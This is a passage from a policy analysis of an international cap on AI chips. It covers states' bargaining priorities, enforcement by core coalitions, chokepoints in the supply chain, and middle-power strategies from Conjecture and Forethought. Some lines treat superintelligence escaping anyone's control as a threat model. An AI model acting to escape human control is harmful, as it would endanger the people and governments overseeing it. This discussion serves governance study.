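| Scheduled cuts by incumbents | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Guaranteed access | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Fund with compulsory payments | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Technology transfer | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Vote on thresholds and inspections | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Exemption for small holdings | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

**India** would probably care most about growth and equal treatment. Yotta's orders alone could multiply the country's stock of chips. India has already refused one treaty that would have kept it permanently below the leaders, and it would find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors without an equal say over China's sites. Money matters less, since India already pays for its own AI programme. The exemption would be nearly useless to India because it has tens of thousands of chips.

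**A least developed African state** such as Uganda has almost the opposite priorities. Most plausible ceilings would not affect it for many years, but a few million dollars and a few million GPU-hours would help immediately. It would also want someone else to pay for inspections. If its government took the Kigali declaration's promise of sovereign compute literally, or feared that incumbents would later lower the ceiling, it might rank room to grow much higher.

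**A Gulf buyer** such as the United Arab Emirates has money and wants chips. Guaranteed access would mainly mean that Washington could not stop its supply or disable chips it had already bought. It would probably oppose cuts by incumbents, because American companies are supposed to fill much of the Abu Dhabi campus. It might also oppose the levy, because the campus's owners would owe $350 million a year if it held its full 7 million H100-equivalents.

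**South Korea** also wants to grow, and it would need a vote to protect its exports. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American company Micron, dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. The country would gain little from technology transfer and might have to give up valuable knowledge.

These interests conflict most over the formula for the ceiling. India would prefer a limit based on population, while one based on electricity supply or investment would suit the Emirates much better. Setting the same ceiling for every country avoids this dispute if it is high enough, but a high ceiling gives incumbents less security.

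The rules against lending would also divide these states. Counting a chip against both the host and the user would close a loophole for China but damage the Gulf's business of hosting American companies. Malaysia and Brazil, which want foreign data centres, might side with the Gulf. India would be asking South Korean companies, among others, to share their technical knowledge. Scheduled cuts would please India, but South Korea would lose memory sales and the Emirates would lose tenants.

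Guaranteed access is the only term in the top four for all these states, but they would want different things from it. Uganda needs computing time it can afford. India wants dependable access to the best models, South Korea wants those models for cyber defence, and the Emirates want a steady supply of chips. Incumbents could probably meet the main demands of Uganda and most other least developed countries for a few billion dollars a year, but the same package would do very little for India.

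## Could a limit be agreed without them?

The United States and China could start a limit on AI chips without most developing countries, because they hold most of the chips. They would struggle to do it without Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which supply things that chip factories cannot soon get elsewhere. If most G77 members refused to take part, the limit would become harder to enforce over time.

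### The case for a small core

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, think a coalition led by the United States and China would probably be enough to govern AI development everywhere. They expect other countries to sign once their leaders understand the danger. The coalition could offer hesitant governments security and computing time for permitted uses, and pressure the rest with sanctions and visa bans. With a small core, fewer governments would also have to agree when the rules need changing.

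The distribution of chips supports this view. The two countries host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. If the same share applied to the world's total stock at the end of 2025, about 2 million H100-equivalents would be in other countries, and American companies own many of those.

In the agreement the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes, members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out and restrict those countries' access to the raw materials their AI industries need. To stop a forbidden project, members could go further, starting with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally seizing or disabling the hardware. The team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, and on the team's own view of superintelligence, a single failure of that kind could be fatal.

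In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose core would be the United States and its allies, probably without China. It would not rely on force, but governments that stayed out would lose their supply of advanced chips, which would give even those that disliked the rules a reason to join. Many steps in chip production have only one to three companies, whereas the items that nuclear exporters have to control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield thinks a register of advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies, TSMC of Taiwan and five American ones.

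Belfield adds that states cannot easily stockpile chips in advance, because each generation is soon out of date. That is true while the leaders keep training larger models. If a treaty stopped them, old chips would stay useful for forbidden training until they wore out, so cutting off supplies would take years to work. He also accepts that critics may find the agreement as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it.

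For now, the core does not exist. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not limit how many chips anyone owns. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips. That dispute was still open afterwards,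 according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### What a state outside could do

A state outside the agreement could host chips that nobody inspects. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that members might secretly move their research there, and that researchers might follow. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a small number would make a difference. Companies there would also have no compliance costs and could undercut competitors inside the agreement, who would then lobby their governments to leave or never join.

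Exceeding a limit on training would not take very many chips. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. That is a hundred times the level at which their draft bans training, and five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At Colossus's price per chip, the hardware would cost $350 million. A Gulf state could easily afford that, and India already has more than 10,000 chips, though they are spread among many companies.

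Better algorithms would make the same cluster more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 10,000 chips could do what needed 270,000 at the start. Progress would probably be much slower if most of the world's researchers had stopped working on AI, and the MIRI team thinks a state with little compute would need many years to make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms.

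The team proposes keeping chips out of such states and forbidding members' citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. These measures would probably work against a poor state acting alone. They would work less well against a rich one that had bought its chips before the agreement started, which is a good reason to bring the Gulf states and India in early.

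### How strong is each lever?

States that supply the chip industry could also threaten to cut off those supplies. The ratings in the table are judgements, and the times run from a government's decision to a noticeable effect on AI developers.

| Lever | Main holders | Strength | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging AI chips | Taiwan | Very strong | Weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Strong | Weeks to months |
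| Wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Japan | Strong | Months |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Very strong | Months for repairs, a year or more for new machines |
| Sites and electricity | Gulf states, Malaysia | Moderate | Hours to cut power |
| Minerals | DR Congo, Chile and others | Weak | Months to years |

**Taiwan** makes 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins them to their memory, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first figure comes from a 2021 source and is probably lower now that TSMC also produces in Arizona. Even so, a Taiwanese embargo would stop most deliveries of new AI chips almost at once. But Taiwan is the state least able to impose one, because it depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would object to it signing a treaty as a state.

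**South Korea's** leverage comes from memory chips, because the American producer Micron could not quickly replace both SK Hynix and Samsung. **Japan's** Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers, and Japanese companies are also important suppliers of photoresists, the chemicals used to print patterns on chips with light, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Factories cannot store photoresists for long. But South Korea switched to its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports in 2019, which shows that a country weakens this kind of leverage by using it.

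**The Netherlands** could stop ASML from selling new lithography machines, but existing factories already have theirs, so a ban would mostly affect factories still under construction. The Dutch could do more damage sooner by withdrawing engineers and spare parts. The United States could push back, because ASML's machines contain American components, and Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Martindale (2026) reports in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while tension remained over restrictions in the American MATCH Act.

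An embargo by any of these four would slow the growth of the leaders' stockpiles but leave them with the chips they already had. The embargoing country would also lose some of its most valuable exports. Brookings advises middle powers not to use these positions as leverage, since doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. These states also have a less confrontational form of influence over a treaty, because a limit needs their active help. Inspectors would need production records from TSMC and the memory makers to know how many new chips existed.

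**Mineral exporters** are in a weaker position. Chips contain small amounts of most minerals, buyers keep stockpiles, and China refines much of the world's supply. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt, and when it suspended exports in 2025, the price more than doubled. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and the AI industry kept growing. A long copper embargo would hurt data centres more, though exporters such as Chile and Zambia could hardly afford one.

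Countries that host data centres can switch one off within hours, but probably only once, because foreign companies would then move their work elsewhere and Washington would stop approving chip exports. Their consent to inspections matters more than their power to shut a site down, since inspectors cannot enter a site in Abu Dhabi or Johor without the local government's permission.

Companies in the AI supply chain do not always operate in their home countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries take part in each. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of the nine is carried out in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, while its own companies supply one. Vietnam's government could close a foreign company's plant, but it could not make the company share its know-how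 or stop it from moving to Malaysia.

### Starting without the superpowers

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company in London, have proposed that middle powers start an agreement themselves. They argue that these countries can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. The usual alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence after winning. That would also leave them exposed if the winner lost control of its AI.

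The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, members would not have to provoke anyone. They would then accept inspections and training limits like those in the MIRI draft, and apply three kinds of pressure to states outside:

- **Trade restrictions.** Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
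- **Rising penalties.** As a state did more dangerous research, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
- **Self-defence.** In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack, which could justify force.

The researchers hope that membership would become more attractive as the group grew. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so neither would want to be left outside.

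The table gives one set of members that would meet both thresholds. It uses rounded IMF figures for GDP at market exchange rates and UN figures for population.

| Members | GDP, 2025 | Share of world GDP | Population, 2025 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $21.1 trillion | 18% | 450 million | 5% |
| Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, Australia | $14.2 trillion | 12% | 310 million | 4% |
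| Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan | $4.4 trillion | 4% | 990 million | 12% |
| Total | $39.7 trillion | 34% | 1.75 billion | 21% |

The rich members reach the GDP threshold easily but have only 9% of the world's people, so the population rule gives large developing countries a good deal of bargaining power. If any one of Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan dropped out, the group would fall below 20% of the world's population and the agreement could not start. Each could hold out for better terms, and a superpower would need to win over only one of them to block the agreement. If India joined, this problem would disappear, because the EU and India alone could pass both thresholds.

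The most obvious objection is that the United States would retaliate. Brookings expects it to respond even to a much milder middle-power project, for example with conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through military alliances. The United States could also offer each member a private deal to leave. Conjecture's researchers accept that their first version did not deal with this, and suggest heavy penalties for defectors. Such penalties might keep members in, but they would also discourage governments from joining.

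Another weakness is that a superpower that expected to have superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous losses for the chance of lasting dominance. The researchers agree, and so include the right to use force, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and few governments would regard a training run as an armed attack. The economic threat is also weaker than it sounds, because the United States and China together produce about 43% of world GDP, roughly twice the share of a group at the 20% threshold that would be trying to isolate them.

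Poor members would suffer most. Pakistan would have to restrict the American and Chinese AI services its businesses use, and might later have to join an embargo on China, its largest supplier and a major creditor. Germany could survive years of lost trade better than Nigeria. A government with few chips would bear these losses mainly to restrain other countries' AI, so it would probably insist on compensation from the richer members before signing.

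### Selling cooperation instead

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, gives middle powers almost the opposite advice. Its advice is mainly for Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it thinks American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence. It argues that these countries should help the United States stay ahead of China and demand dependable access to the best AI in return. It also wants them to host data centres, invest in the leading companies and use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive.

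Forethought argues that the companies that build a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of its value. The rest goes to people with factories, skills and customers, most of whom live outside the United States. A country with dependable access could therefore stay prosperous without a frontier model of its own.

The hard part is making the United States keep its side of the bargain. Forethought says middle powers must be able to credibly threaten to side with China, and ultimately to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if access ended. If the United States seemed about to dominate the world, Forethought says, they should ask for a slowdown and for AI that refuses to help the United States crush other countries. Forethought admits that the United States may refuse to slow down, and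 that other countries would struggle to verify whether the AI would refuse.

A threat by Japan, South Korea or Taiwan to side with China would not be very credible today. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, Taiwan fears a Chinese invasion, and China has too few advanced chips to replace American supplies. But they could realistically bargain more quietly, because the United States needs their factories.

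Which plan is better depends largely on what the main danger is. If superintelligence would probably escape anyone's control, having access to it would not protect a country, and Conjecture's plan makes more sense despite its costs. If the main danger is American or Chinese dominance, Forethought's plan is cheaper and easier to begin. Neither would do much for a country like Uganda, which has no chip industry to bargain with and would struggle to afford a trade war.

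### Could they bargain together?

Chip-making middle powers have few people but far more leverage than the G77, which has most of the world's population. Together, the two groups could demand most of the terms latecomers are likely to want, and a limit they supported would be much more widely accepted than one set by the United States and China alone. But cooperation would be difficult, partly because of the G77's relationship with China.

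China speaks jointly with the G77 on export restrictions and access to technology, where their interests are similar. Under a limit, though, China would be an incumbent. The MIRI draft gives it a veto over other countries' chip purchases and training runs, and it would have little reason to help Brazil or Kenya remove that veto. Climate negotiations offer a partial model. The G77 and China make joint statements, but small island states and the least developed countries also have their own groups, which have pressed large emitters, including China, for faster cuts. States with few chips could form similar groups to press the incumbents on AI, including China.

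Rival blocs divide the members further. India belongs to Pax Silica. Brazil was among the first signatories of the agreement creating China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia and Pakistan were too, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi presents the organisation as an answer to the Global South's demands. Membership need not stop a government from bargaining independently, and Brookings notes that Kazakhstan joined both groups. But Washington could object to a bloc of middle powers, because the draft American letter on exclusive membership includes a general objection to "duplicative initiatives".

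Many governments may also not know what they have to bargain with, such as a position in chip packaging or materials. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents for references to 137 elements. About a third of all references concerned four elements: public investment, standards, rules on hosting data, and national datasets. The documents never mentioned a third of the elements.

Smaller groups, each with a single demand, would be easier to organise than one bloc. The four main chip-making states could ask for seats on any council that sets production limits. Data-centre hosts could agree on common conditions for inspections, so that companies could not play them off against each other. Populous countries could refuse to endorse a limit that froze their chip holdings.

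Developing countries and middle powers may not have long to prepare. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. If a serious AI disaster persuaded Washington and Beijing to act, they might settle the main terms in weeks, probably before the G77 had finished drafting its first statement on chip limits.
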